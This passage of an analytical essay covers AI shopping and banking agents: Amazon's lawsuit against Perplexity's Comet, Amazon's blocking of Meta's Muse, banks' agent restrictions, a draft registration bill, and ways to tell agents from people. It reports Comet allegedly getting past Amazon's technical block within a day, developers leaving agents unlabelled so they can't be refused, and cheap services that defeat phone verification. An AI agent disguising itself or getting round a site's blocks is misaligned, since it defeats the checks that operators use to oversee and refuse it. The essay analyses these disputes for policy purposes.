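Successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy, which raises the fear of an AI oligarchy. A related fear is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over more of the work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib respond that if AI does much of the work, then without A-corps the profits might go to the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone.

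This is a good reply to the assumption that refusing A-corps would keep wealth evenly spread. But the basic design would let a few large AI companies own most A-corps. The result for ordinary people would then depend on taxes and competition law, much as it would without A-corps.

The reply to the objection about lost political influence is that people could still vote to forbid AI in critical sectors, or to let an A-corp grow only after it had shown that it was trustworthy. This seems the weakest reply, because the objection is partly that people might lose the ability to pass such laws. Rich A-corps could pay for lobbying and advertising, and a government that depended on their taxes would hesitate to restrict them. Limits on their size would be much easier to pass before the first A-corps became rich.

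## What happened when shops and banks shut agents out

By the end of 2026, several shops and banks had tried to keep agents out without waiting for a register or a new law. Most of the agents they refused were working for a customer, who had often given the agent a password. The longest dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser can shop for its users.

### Amazon's attempts to keep Perplexity out

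The dispute began in November 2024 with "Buy with Pro", a feature for ordering goods through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba (2025), complained that this broke Amazon's Prime membership terms and could make it hard for customers to return goods. Kaba says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's shop until the two companies reached an agreement.

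In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser much like Google Chrome with an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can log in to her own Amazon account and tell the Assistant to find and order something. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit this.

A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program making the request. Perplexity chose not to use this string to show when the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted the label so that it could block the Assistant, which also gave Perplexity a good reason to leave it out. Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome.

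On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the user-agent string after the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that Comet's assistant might miss the best price or delivery option and that criminals could trick Comet into handing over customers' data. Perplexity told Insurance Journal (2025) that users' passwords stayed on their devices. It added that Amazon should welcome easier shopping but was "more interested in serving you ads".

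On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and told it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The judge delayed the order for a week, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction.

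### Why the court held that the user enters Amazon

Amazon had sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote for a three-judge panel that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed a computer at all.

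The argument depends on how Comet works. When a user asks the Assistant for a television, the browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction on where to go next. The browser then carries out the instruction. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

The Supreme Court has defined "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one. The law applies to "whoever" does this, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so the judges had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers. They decided it was the user, because Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

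Amazon reasonably replied that although the user asks for a television, Perplexity's servers choose each step, so Perplexity is arguably operating the user's computer remotely. Someone who tells a friend over the phone what to click hasn't entered the website in any ordinary sense, but someone who takes over the friend's mouse probably has. The Assistant seems to fall between the two, since the user can watch what it does but doesn't click anything herself.

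The judges also favoured Perplexity because the anti-hacking law is mainly criminal, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, said the ruling also protected journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study online platforms.

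The panel also found little evidence of harm. Amazon's expert had listed several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. The claim that agents make shopping on Amazon worse was too abstract for the judges, partly because customers had chosen to use the Assistant.

### What Amazon can still try

The court ruled only on what was likely, given the evidence so far, and said that a company with more control over its agent might count as entering a website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's summary, warns that agents with more autonomy, or agents whose developers' servers contact a website directly, could still break the anti-hacking laws.

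The judges also never decided whether a shop can refuse an agent that its customer has let in, which is the question that matters most for exclusion. An older case suggests that it sometimes can. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages. If a court found that the developer of another agent was entering Amazon's computers, a letter like Kaba's might be enough to make the entry illegal.

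Amazon can also rely on contracts. In a footnote, Judge Smith wrote that the ruling doesn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray points to a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. LinkedIn lost on the anti-hacking law in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a permanent injunction and a $500,000 judgment.

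Amazon may find it harder to use contracts against Perplexity. Amazon's customers have most clearly accepted its terms, and it could close the accounts of those who use Comet, but it would lose their business. To stop Perplexity itself, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted the terms or had wrongly encouraged customers to break them.

Konnath's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026) reported in August that Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

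Amazon then rewrote its complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the new version relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. This could matter because the August ruling rested on an account of what those servers do. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable.

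In the latest ruling, at the start of December, the judge dismissed part of the new complaint but let Amazon continue with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still had to prove those claims, and more than a year after it sued, it had no court order in force against Comet.

### Muse, and other bans

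Meta's assistant Muse appeared on 8 September 2026. Amazon began blocking it twelve days later, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers who used Muse saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent had broken the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

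Meta might be in a weaker legal position than Perplexity. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. If that machine is on Meta's servers rather than the shopper's own device, Meta's computers are contacting Amazon's directly, which Perplexity's didn't do. Amazon has declined to say whether it will sue.

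Amazon says apps that buy from other businesses should let those businesses decide whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It says its own tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon probably does want businesses to have this choice, but also wants to protect its advertising income, which an agent threatens by ignoring advertisements and recommendations.

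Nobody has published figures on how many Muse users still manage to buy from Amazon. The block didn't stop people from shopping with Muse, which placed more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network by Black Friday. For now Amazon loses little by refusing, but The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) points out that if more people buy through agents, the agents could buy from other shops instead. In April Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was talking to agent developers to find an arrangement that worked for everyone.

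The airline Delta and the review site Yelp have shut agents out too.

### What each bank did

In October 2026 several large American banks announced their own restrictions on agents. They used three measures that are easy to confuse: blocking agents from logging in, letting them read an account but not move money, and letting them in but making the customer pay for the agents' mistakes.

| Bank | Outside agents acting in an account | Who bears the loss from an agent's mistake |
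|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks those it detects | Customer, under new terms |
| Citigroup | Does not permit them | Customer, under terms added in November |
| Bank of America | Limits them while it works out liability | Customer, if they shared a password |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised ones that try to move money | No new terms reported |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but may end access at any time | Customer, under terms from 24 November |

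On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's policy on AI agents during a call with investors. "You don't want rogue agents," he said (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). A spokesperson said the bank refuses agents that use customers' passwords "when we detect" them. Customers can still share their balances through an open banking provider, a company such as Plaid that passes account data to other services with the customer's permission. An agent connected this way can see that a bill is due but can't pay it.

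JPMorgan has also rewritten its Digital Services Agreement so it can treat anything an agent does with a customer's password as the customer's own instruction. The National Law Review gives the start date as 1 January 2027, but Durva More writes in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* that the agreement took effect on 27 October. The bank may have published the terms in October to apply from January, but neither account explains the difference.

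Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, though it too allows limited read access through open banking. The terms it added in November put nearly all the risk on customers who break this rule. Citi can treat a payment as authorised even if the agent misunderstood its instructions or went beyond them. If somebody steals the customer's password from the agent's developer, Citi can treat the thief's transactions as authorised too. The terms are subject to applicable law, so a court might not enforce all of them.

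Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who would be liable for payments an agent authorises. The Paypers reports that the bank wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and that it is working with agent developers so that customers don't lose track of funds an agent has moved. The bank has told customers never to give their password to an AI tool, and says they are responsible for what follows if they do.

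Schwab, a brokerage as well as a bank, is building connections that will let agents view accounts but not move money. It has also launched its own assistant, Charley.

Wells Fargo chose not to block agents. Under its new terms, customers use agents at their own risk, every transaction an agent starts counts as authorised, and the bank has no duty to monitor what agents do.

A customer's liability matters most when a block fails, because nobody loses money if JPMorgan stops an agent at the login page. If an agent gets through unnoticed and pays a $200 bill as $2,000, the new terms protect the bank by letting it say that the customer authorised the payment.

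These terms might also deter people from using an agent at all. Suppose a customer keeps $10,000 in an account that pays 0.1%, and an agent could earn her another $320 to $490 a year by moving it to one that pays between 3.3% and 5%. If the agent had a 1% chance each year of losing the whole sum, and she had to bear the loss, her expected loss would be $100 a year and the agent would still be worth using. With a 5% chance, her expected loss would be $500 and she would do better without it. But the terms can deter her only if she knows about them, and many people don't read them.

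### Ten to twenty a week

Figures on results are rare, but Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said in October that 10 to 20 times a week the firm blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money. That seems very low for a company with millions of clients.

The count doesn't include the agents that Schwab failed to notice. If Schwab blocks B attempts a week, and these are a fraction d of all attempts, then there are B/d attempts a week and B(1 − d)/d get through. If it blocks 15 a week, about two get through if it catches 90% of attempts, 135 if it catches 10%, and nearly 1,500 if it catches 1%. Wurster's figure is consistent with all three.

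There is some reason to worry that d is low. The National Law Review says that a bank's systems can't distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer. Schwab does catch some agents, so this can't be entirely true, but it may be true of an agent whose developer has worked to disguise it.

A change in the count would also be hard to interpret. If it fell to five a week, clients might have stopped using agents, or the agents might have become better at passing as people. The count covers only attempts to move money, so it omits agents that logged in to read a balance. Schwab could learn more by sending its own test agents into dummy accounts and counting how many it caught, though it would still learn little about agents it hadn't thought of.

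### Security, liability and cheap deposits

The banks say they are protecting their customers, and they have a good case. An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, with no separate limits or record of its actions. Sharing the password also undermines the extra login checks meant to show that the customer is present. A criminal could trick the agent into changing where a payment goes, or break into the company that stores the password.

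Some of the evidence Hong cites for the danger is less relevant. A Cloud Security Alliance research note describes a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Those agents were working for thieves, so refusing Muse would not have stopped them.

The worry about liability also seems genuine. If an agent misreads an instruction and sends $5,000 to the wrong person, the customer, the bank and the developer can each plausibly blame one of the others. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law may need to be clearer about how a customer authorises software to make payments.

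But the banks could lose a lot of money if agents worked well. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move idle cash to wherever it earned the most. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined profits.

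This figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because it assumes that the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, including money that people and businesses keep at hand to pay bills. Customers can already move their savings in a few minutes, and many don't bother. An agent would remove the effort, but not everyone will use one. If the banks had to pay 3% on only a tenth of these deposits, the $4.7 billion cost would still be a strong reason to delay.

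The banks have only partly behaved as if deposits were their main concern. They told regulators that agents could move deposits away, but most of them still let agents read balances. An agent that can read a user's balance can tell her that she would earn $400 more elsewhere, and she can then make the transfer herself. Wells Fargo, one of the three banks in Slok's estimate, hasn't blocked agents at all.

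Banks' motives for shutting agents out will be easier to judge once somebody has settled who is liable. A bank that cares mostly about security should then be willing to give agents their own limited credential, with a spending cap and a record of each action. If that credential can pay bills but can't move savings to a rival bank, customers will have reason to suspect that the bank is protecting its deposits. Banks' own assistants raise the same suspicion, since a bank has little reason to build one that recommends a competitor.

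Some financial firms have compromised by giving AI agents limited access. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to their investment accounts. The assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. They can prepare trades, but the customer has to approve each one.

### A bill to limit blocking

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows why developers may not want to label their agents. A label makes an agent easier to observe but also easier to refuse, so a developer that expects a refusal will leave it off. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would address this by requiring developers to register while limiting large platforms' power to turn agents away.

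The draft covers "custodial user agents", software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform for her. According to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, a platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The definition includes shops, social media and personal finance services, so it would cover Amazon and probably the biggest banks.

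Each agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It could at first declare that it met the rules, and the FTC or an independent certifier would evaluate the declaration within 180 days. The provider would owe its users duties of loyalty and care that no contract could waive. It would have to keep a record of what its agent did, and it couldn't use users' data for advertising. The advertising rule could be a problem for Meta, which earns most of its money from ads.

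In return, a large platform would have to maintain an interface for registered agents, and couldn't change it to block them unreasonably. If the platform gave its own agent access, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent interface. It could still refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered, had repeatedly helped fraudsters, or had kept acting after the user withdrew permission. It could also set security standards, but it would have to publish them and explain each refusal. A rejected provider could appeal to the FTC, which could order the platform to let the agent in if the refusal was arbitrary.

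Under such a law, Perplexity would have had to identify the Assistant, and Amazon could not have refused the Assistant just to keep customers on its own shopping pages. Amazon would probably have cited security instead, and the FTC would then have had to weigh evidence that the Ninth Circuit found weak.

The early declaration looks like the main weakness. A dishonest provider could register, collect thousands of passwords and disappear within the 180 days before anyone evaluated it. The draft also leaves out smaller shops and banks, which could still refuse any agent.

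The draft is a long way from becoming law. CBS News reported in *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* that Warner released it for comment before formally introducing it. He was still promoting it in October.

### The open banking rule

The other unsettled rule concerns data held by banks. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a rule under Section 1033 of a 2010 financial reform law. The rule required banks to share a customer's account data, free of charge, with third parties the customer had authorised. The CFPB wanted to replace "screen scraping", in which a company logs in with a customer's password and copies the data. An agent that logs in with a password does something very similar, but it can also take actions in the account.

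Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The largest banks' deadline to comply, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. By then the CFPB had decided to reconsider the rule, and in August 2026 it sent a new proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. It had not published a final rule when the National Law Review described the banks' restrictions that autumn. It still has to decide whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative, which might include an agent's developer.

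Even the original rule would not have let Muse pay a bill, because it was about sharing data. But the rule could still affect how willing banks are to deal with agents. If banks could charge agents for a secure connection, they would have more reason to build one. The fee might also lead some developers to keep asking for passwords, particularly if banks rarely caught them.

### Agents that have no user to answer for them

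Most of these refusals don't shut agents out completely. Amazon says Perplexity got past its barrier within a day, and Muse's users could shop elsewhere. A JPMorgan customer can let an agent read her account and then make the payment herself. Still, each refusal adds enough inconvenience that many customers will give up on the agent, at least at that shop or bank. Blocks might work better if courts backed them, but Amazon has sought that backing and so far mostly failed to get it.

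Shops may still be able to keep out ownerless agents. The Ninth Circuit said that the user had entered Amazon's computers, and that reasoning relied on there being a user. If nobody had directed the agent, the judges would have had to consider whoever released it or whoever rented it a server, and they didn't explain how. They also objected that an injunction would limit consumers' choice. Refusing an agent that is buying only for itself takes no choice away from consumers, so a court might be much more willing to help the shop.

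The banks' measures don't work as well against agents without owners. Making the customer liable has no effect when an agent isn't acting for a customer. The October restrictions apply to agents that enter existing accounts, and know-your-customer checks would normally stop an ownerless agent from opening a new one. Such an agent could use a willing person's account, and it would then look much like Muse to the bank. Schwab's count might include an agent like that, but Schwab has no obvious way to tell.

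Amazon also knew whom to contact when it wanted Comet to stop. Its lawyer sent a letter to Perplexity's chief executive in San Francisco and gave him until five o'clock on Monday to agree.

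## Whether an identity check can tell an agent from a person

A shop or bank that wants to refuse agents first has to recognise them. It can ask visitors for several kinds of proof, but most of these show who owns an account or who made a program, not whether a person or software is making the request.

### Passwords and labels

A bank can't easily tell a customer from an agent that has her password, because a password shows only that the visitor knows it. If the bank also sends a code to her phone, entering it shows only that the visitor can read her messages or that she has passed the code on.

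Some services give programs their own access key, called an API token. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that a token usually identifies a user or a device, and doesn't connect what the same agent does at different services. If a hotel site cancels a misbehaving agent's token, the agent can carry on at an airline's site. CAPTCHAs try to detect software without identifying it. Chan and colleagues expected them to be only a stopgap, because programs were already getting better at passing them.

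A developer can also label its agent in the user-agent string, the line of text that Perplexity chose not to change for Comet. But nobody checks the label, and Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that anyone can copy another agent's. A developer may have an innocent reason to label an agent as Chrome, since many agents run inside a similar browser and some pages may not display properly without that label. So a Chrome label is poor evidence that a person is present, and fairly poor evidence that a developer is hiding something.

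Technical details of the software don't identify a particular agent either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a fingerprint computed from a model's files. Two agents built on the same release have the same fingerprint, so it can identify the model but not the agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers publish about 30 prominent agents, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. A website could check seven of the agents by their stable labels and published internet addresses. Six explicitly used labels like Chrome's and internet addresses like those of homes or offices. The makers of one agent advertised that it browsed "like a human". Companies that sell tools for building agents generally left disclosure to the businesses using them.

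These figures count products rather than visits, and an agent with no documented practice of identifying itself might still do so. Disclosure could be less common when measured by visits, because the popular agent Muse came out after the survey and, according to Amazon, didn't identify itself. Meta has since said it is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer, according to the National Law Review.

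A government could make labels compulsory, which Chan and colleagues compare to existing laws that require bots to disclose that they are bots. Many of the 21 would probably comply, since large companies tend to obey clear rules, but a fraudster running an agent at home would be much less likely to.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature is much harder to copy than a label. The agent's provider keeps a private key secret and publishes a public key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

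The draft standard behind Web Bot Auth, edited by Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google), describes how an agent can sign its requests to websites. When an agent requests a page about a television from a shop, the request carries a signature and the web address where the agent's provider publishes its public keys. The shop fetches the keys and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with one of the matching private keys signed the request. The shop can then admit, slow down or refuse all requests from that provider, and it can recognise the provider later even if the keys have changed.

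Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anybody authorised the purchase. The signature has to cover which website the request is for, but the agent must sign more than this if the shop wants proof of what the agent ordered. A provider can also abandon its web address and start again with another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". The draft was not yet a finished standard in September 2026. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

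Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same signing method but also has Visa vouch for the agent. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets each agent before giving it a key. According to Visa, the agent can then signal to a shop that it wants to buy a specific product, and send data that helps the shop recognise the customer. The signature shows only that the request comes from a source Visa approved, although Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that checking it ensures the source is trustworthy. An agent that began to malfunction after vetting could presumably go on producing valid signatures until Visa withdrew its key.

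### Who gave permission, and for what

A delegation credential is a signed record that a named person has authorised a particular agent to do specified things. Suppose a shopper signs one that lets her agent buy a television for up to $500 before Friday. The shop can check her signature, the price and the date before it takes her money. The tokens an A-corp issues work similarly.

Unlike a password or a provider's signature, this credential connects a particular purchase to a person's permission, which helps establish what *How to Count AIs* calls thin identity. It doesn't show that she understood what she was signing or that the agent chose well, since a $480 television that doesn't suit her games console would still satisfy it.

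Chan and colleagues propose an ID that would tell a shop more about the agent itself. It would identify one instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session, and give or link to information such as safety tests, past incidents and any other instances that instance had created. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. An ID for the model alone would not be enough, because an attacker may have hijacked one session and not another.

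A shop could rely on such an ID only if nobody had altered it on the way, the claimed author had written it, and it belonged to the instance that presented it. Existing cryptography can help with all three, but the shop would also have to trust the author, which cryptography can't help with.

In one of the paper's examples, the police use the links between IDs to trace scam phone calls by several agents back to one user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might manage this without IDs, though more slowly, and that the scammer could use agents that don't have them. A phone company could respond by requiring an ID before connecting a call. They suggest requiring IDs mainly for large payments and for services that let agents contact people. They suggest that other services still accept agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how many requests those agents can make, and let agents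 that show an ID skip CAPTCHAs.

Know Your Agent, or KYA, applies a similar idea to finance. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) divides it into five checks: identity, capability, authority, provenance and recourse. Suppose a wholesaler receives orders from an agent that buys stock for a small shop. The identity check establishes who operates the agent and which person or company is legally behind it. The capability check covers which model and tools the agent uses and what it can do with them. Authority concerns what the agent is allowed to do, such as spending up to $1,000 a day with approved suppliers. Provenance is the evidence that connects an order to an instruction, a data source and a version of the software. Recourse means that somebody can stop the agent, dispute the order or correct a mistake.

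Gong stresses the difference between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. It may be able to send $50,000 but have permission to send only $100. The checks also have to continue after the agent first passes them, because its developer may change the model or give it new tools.

KYA depends heavily on knowing the person or company behind the agent. In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers argues that even the strongest version fails if the check on that person or company is poor. He runs Socure, an identity verification company, so he has an interest in saying this, but it seems right. If a wholesaler's customer is a company registered under a false name, careful records of its agent's tools won't help much when a bill goes unpaid. Registration alone can also mean very little. Gong cites research on a public registry for blockchain agents in which many entries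 were placeholders, not working agents.

### When a visitor shows no credential

A credential can show that a cooperating agent is an agent. A visitor without one may be a person, an ordinary program such as a search engine's crawler, or an agent whose developer left the credential out. In their later paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues observe that a service that expects only agents could require an ID from every visitor, but a service that also deals with others would find this harder. A checkout reserved for agents can turn away anybody without a credential, but Amazon's ordinary shop can't, because nearly all its customers are people.

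The shop or bank therefore has to guess from a visitor's behavior whether it is an agent or a person. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 logins, 1% of them by agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| **People** | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

More than half of the logins the detector flags are by people, even though it flags 95% of agents and only 1% of people, because there are 99 times as many people as agents. If the bank blocked every flagged login, it would turn away 9,900 genuine customers to stop 9,500 agents, and 500 agents would still get in.

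The bank could make the detector more cautious about flagging logins. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people, 990 customers would be affected, but it would probably miss more agents. Alternatively, the bank could send the 19,400 flagged logins to a second check, such as a phone call. That would be much less trouble than calling everybody, though it wouldn't catch the 500 agents that the detector missed.

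Labels would make a smaller share of the detector's flags correct. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 agents began to sign their requests and used a separate entrance. The detector would catch 950 of the remaining 1,000 and would still flag 9,900 people, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The bank would be better off overall, because it would know about 9,950 agents instead of 9,500. But the agents left in the ordinary traffic would be the ones whose developers didn't cooperate, and each would be harder to pick out from the false alarms.

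If agents became much more common, flags would be more reliable. If agents made 20% of logins, about 96% of the same detector's flags would be correct, but 10,000 agents would get through unnoticed, 20 times as many as before.

### Asking everyone to prove they are human

A bank that wants to exclude agents reliably needs positive proof that each customer is a person, because the lack of an agent credential doesn't prove it. The least intrusive proposal is a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person that doesn't reveal which one. An issuer might check once that an applicant is human and doesn't already have a credential. The applicant could then show shops that she had passed the check without giving her name.

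An identity credential would prove that a person obtained it, but not that she is the one using it now. She could let an agent present it, much as she could share a password, and she would have good reason to if she wanted the agent to do her shopping. The agent would then pass as a person even if the credential were impossible to forge, because it would be using a genuine one.

Chan and colleagues discuss the same problem with IDs for AI systems. Someone could lend an ID or use it to obtain something for someone else, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues think people might hesitate to lend an ID if the borrower could permanently damage its reputation. That risk would deter people from lending a personhood credential only if shops could recognise the credential each time it was used, which would remove some of its anonymity.

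A bank could instead ask for a live check, such as a face scan, at every login. That would be better evidence that a person was there, but she could hand over to her agent immediately afterwards. A scan before every payment would be harder to get around this way, but it would be much the same as asking her to approve each payment. That might be worth doing anyway, though an agent could still do everything up to the approval.

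Personhood credentials would be more useful for limiting the number of accounts. If each person could have only one credential, and a shop allowed one account per credential, a reseller who wanted a thousand accounts would need to borrow credentials from about a thousand people. That could seriously hinder fake reviews or bulk buying, but it would be a much smaller obstacle to a single ownerless agent, which might need only one willing person.

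Requiring proof of personhood would mainly burden people who have never used an agent. In the bank example, if the proof took ten seconds, the 990,000 human logins would take an extra 2,750 hours in total. If 2% of those logins were by people who couldn't or wouldn't provide the proof, the bank would refuse 19,800 of them, twice as many as the detector wrongly flagged. The ten seconds and the 2% are invented, but some groups would be refused more often than others, probably including people without a recent phone or the right documents and people with good reasons to remain anonymous. Some disabled people operate websites through software, and a check meant to detect software might shut them out too.

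Identity checks can also put privacy at risk even when a shop never sees a name. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activity could reveal who its user is, and that companies might follow an ID from one service to another as they follow people with cookies. Companies might also rank users by how risky they seem and unfairly refuse some of them. A personhood credential could create similar problems if shops could tell that they had seen the same one. Its designers would have to prevent this while still letting each shop limit how many accounts a person opens.

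### How much existing checks let through

Banks' existing know-your-customer (KYC) checks require more than proof that a customer is a person, but a delegated agent can still run an account whose owner passed them honestly. An agent without an owner can't pass as a person so easily, but a company can also hold an account, and someone has to establish who owns the company.

In an experiment reported in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2015), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They emailed firms that form companies for customers and asked how much it would cost and which identity documents they would need. International rules require these firms to establish who their customers are. The researchers randomly varied the emails so that some of the imaginary customers looked much riskier than others.

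The first round, in 2010 and 2011, consisted of 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 firms. About three in five received no reply. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 22% of the firms that did reply asked for no identification. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 11 firms to be offered an untraceable company. The average was about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. American firms seldom answered, but more than 40% of those that did were willing to proceed without identification.

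*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms weren't consistently more careful with riskier customers. When an email suggested a link to terrorism, fewer firms offered an anonymous company, but fewer also asked for proper documents. An offer to pay extra made firms less likely to follow the rules. Mentioning international law made no significant difference.

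The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 approaches. Of these, 10% led to an offer without identification, compared with 8.7% a decade earlier. Findley and colleagues don't conclude that checks got worse, because the difference is small and the two groups of firms were not the same. But there was no sign of improvement, although several governments had introduced public registers of company owners in the meantime. These registers often accept what people declare without proof, and the British one listed an owner called Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven".

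Rules seem to have some effect. Firms in offshore centres, which had come under pressure to tighten their laws, complied better than firms elsewhere. Stricter laws went with better compliance across the places the researchers compared, but differences in the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance.

The experiment measured what firms were willing to do by email, and some might have asked for documents before finishing the job. A bank would also run its own checks before opening an account for the company. Still, software can keep applying cheaply, as it can when looking for a careless server company. If each approach independently had a 9% chance of success, 25 approaches would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

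Weaker checks are very cheap to get past. Many websites confirm a new account by sending a code to a phone, and sellers openly offer to pass this check for fake accounts. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what they charge, covering more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. For an Amazon account, the worldwide average was $0.12.

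These prices somewhat understate the real cost, because the service doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. At 21%, a buyer would need about five attempts for each working account. The index covers only codes sent by text message, so it doesn't show the cost of getting past an identity document check.

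The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. A country can therefore make fake accounts much more expensive. 10,000 accounts would cost about $2,600 at the American price and $49,300 at the Japanese price, a difference that might well deter a buyer. An agent that needed only one account would pay $4.93 at the Japanese price, less than the cost of running many agents for a day.

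Sellers also adapt to rules in one country by selling accounts registered in another. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian accounts. Sellers based in Russia continued to sell accounts registered in other countries.

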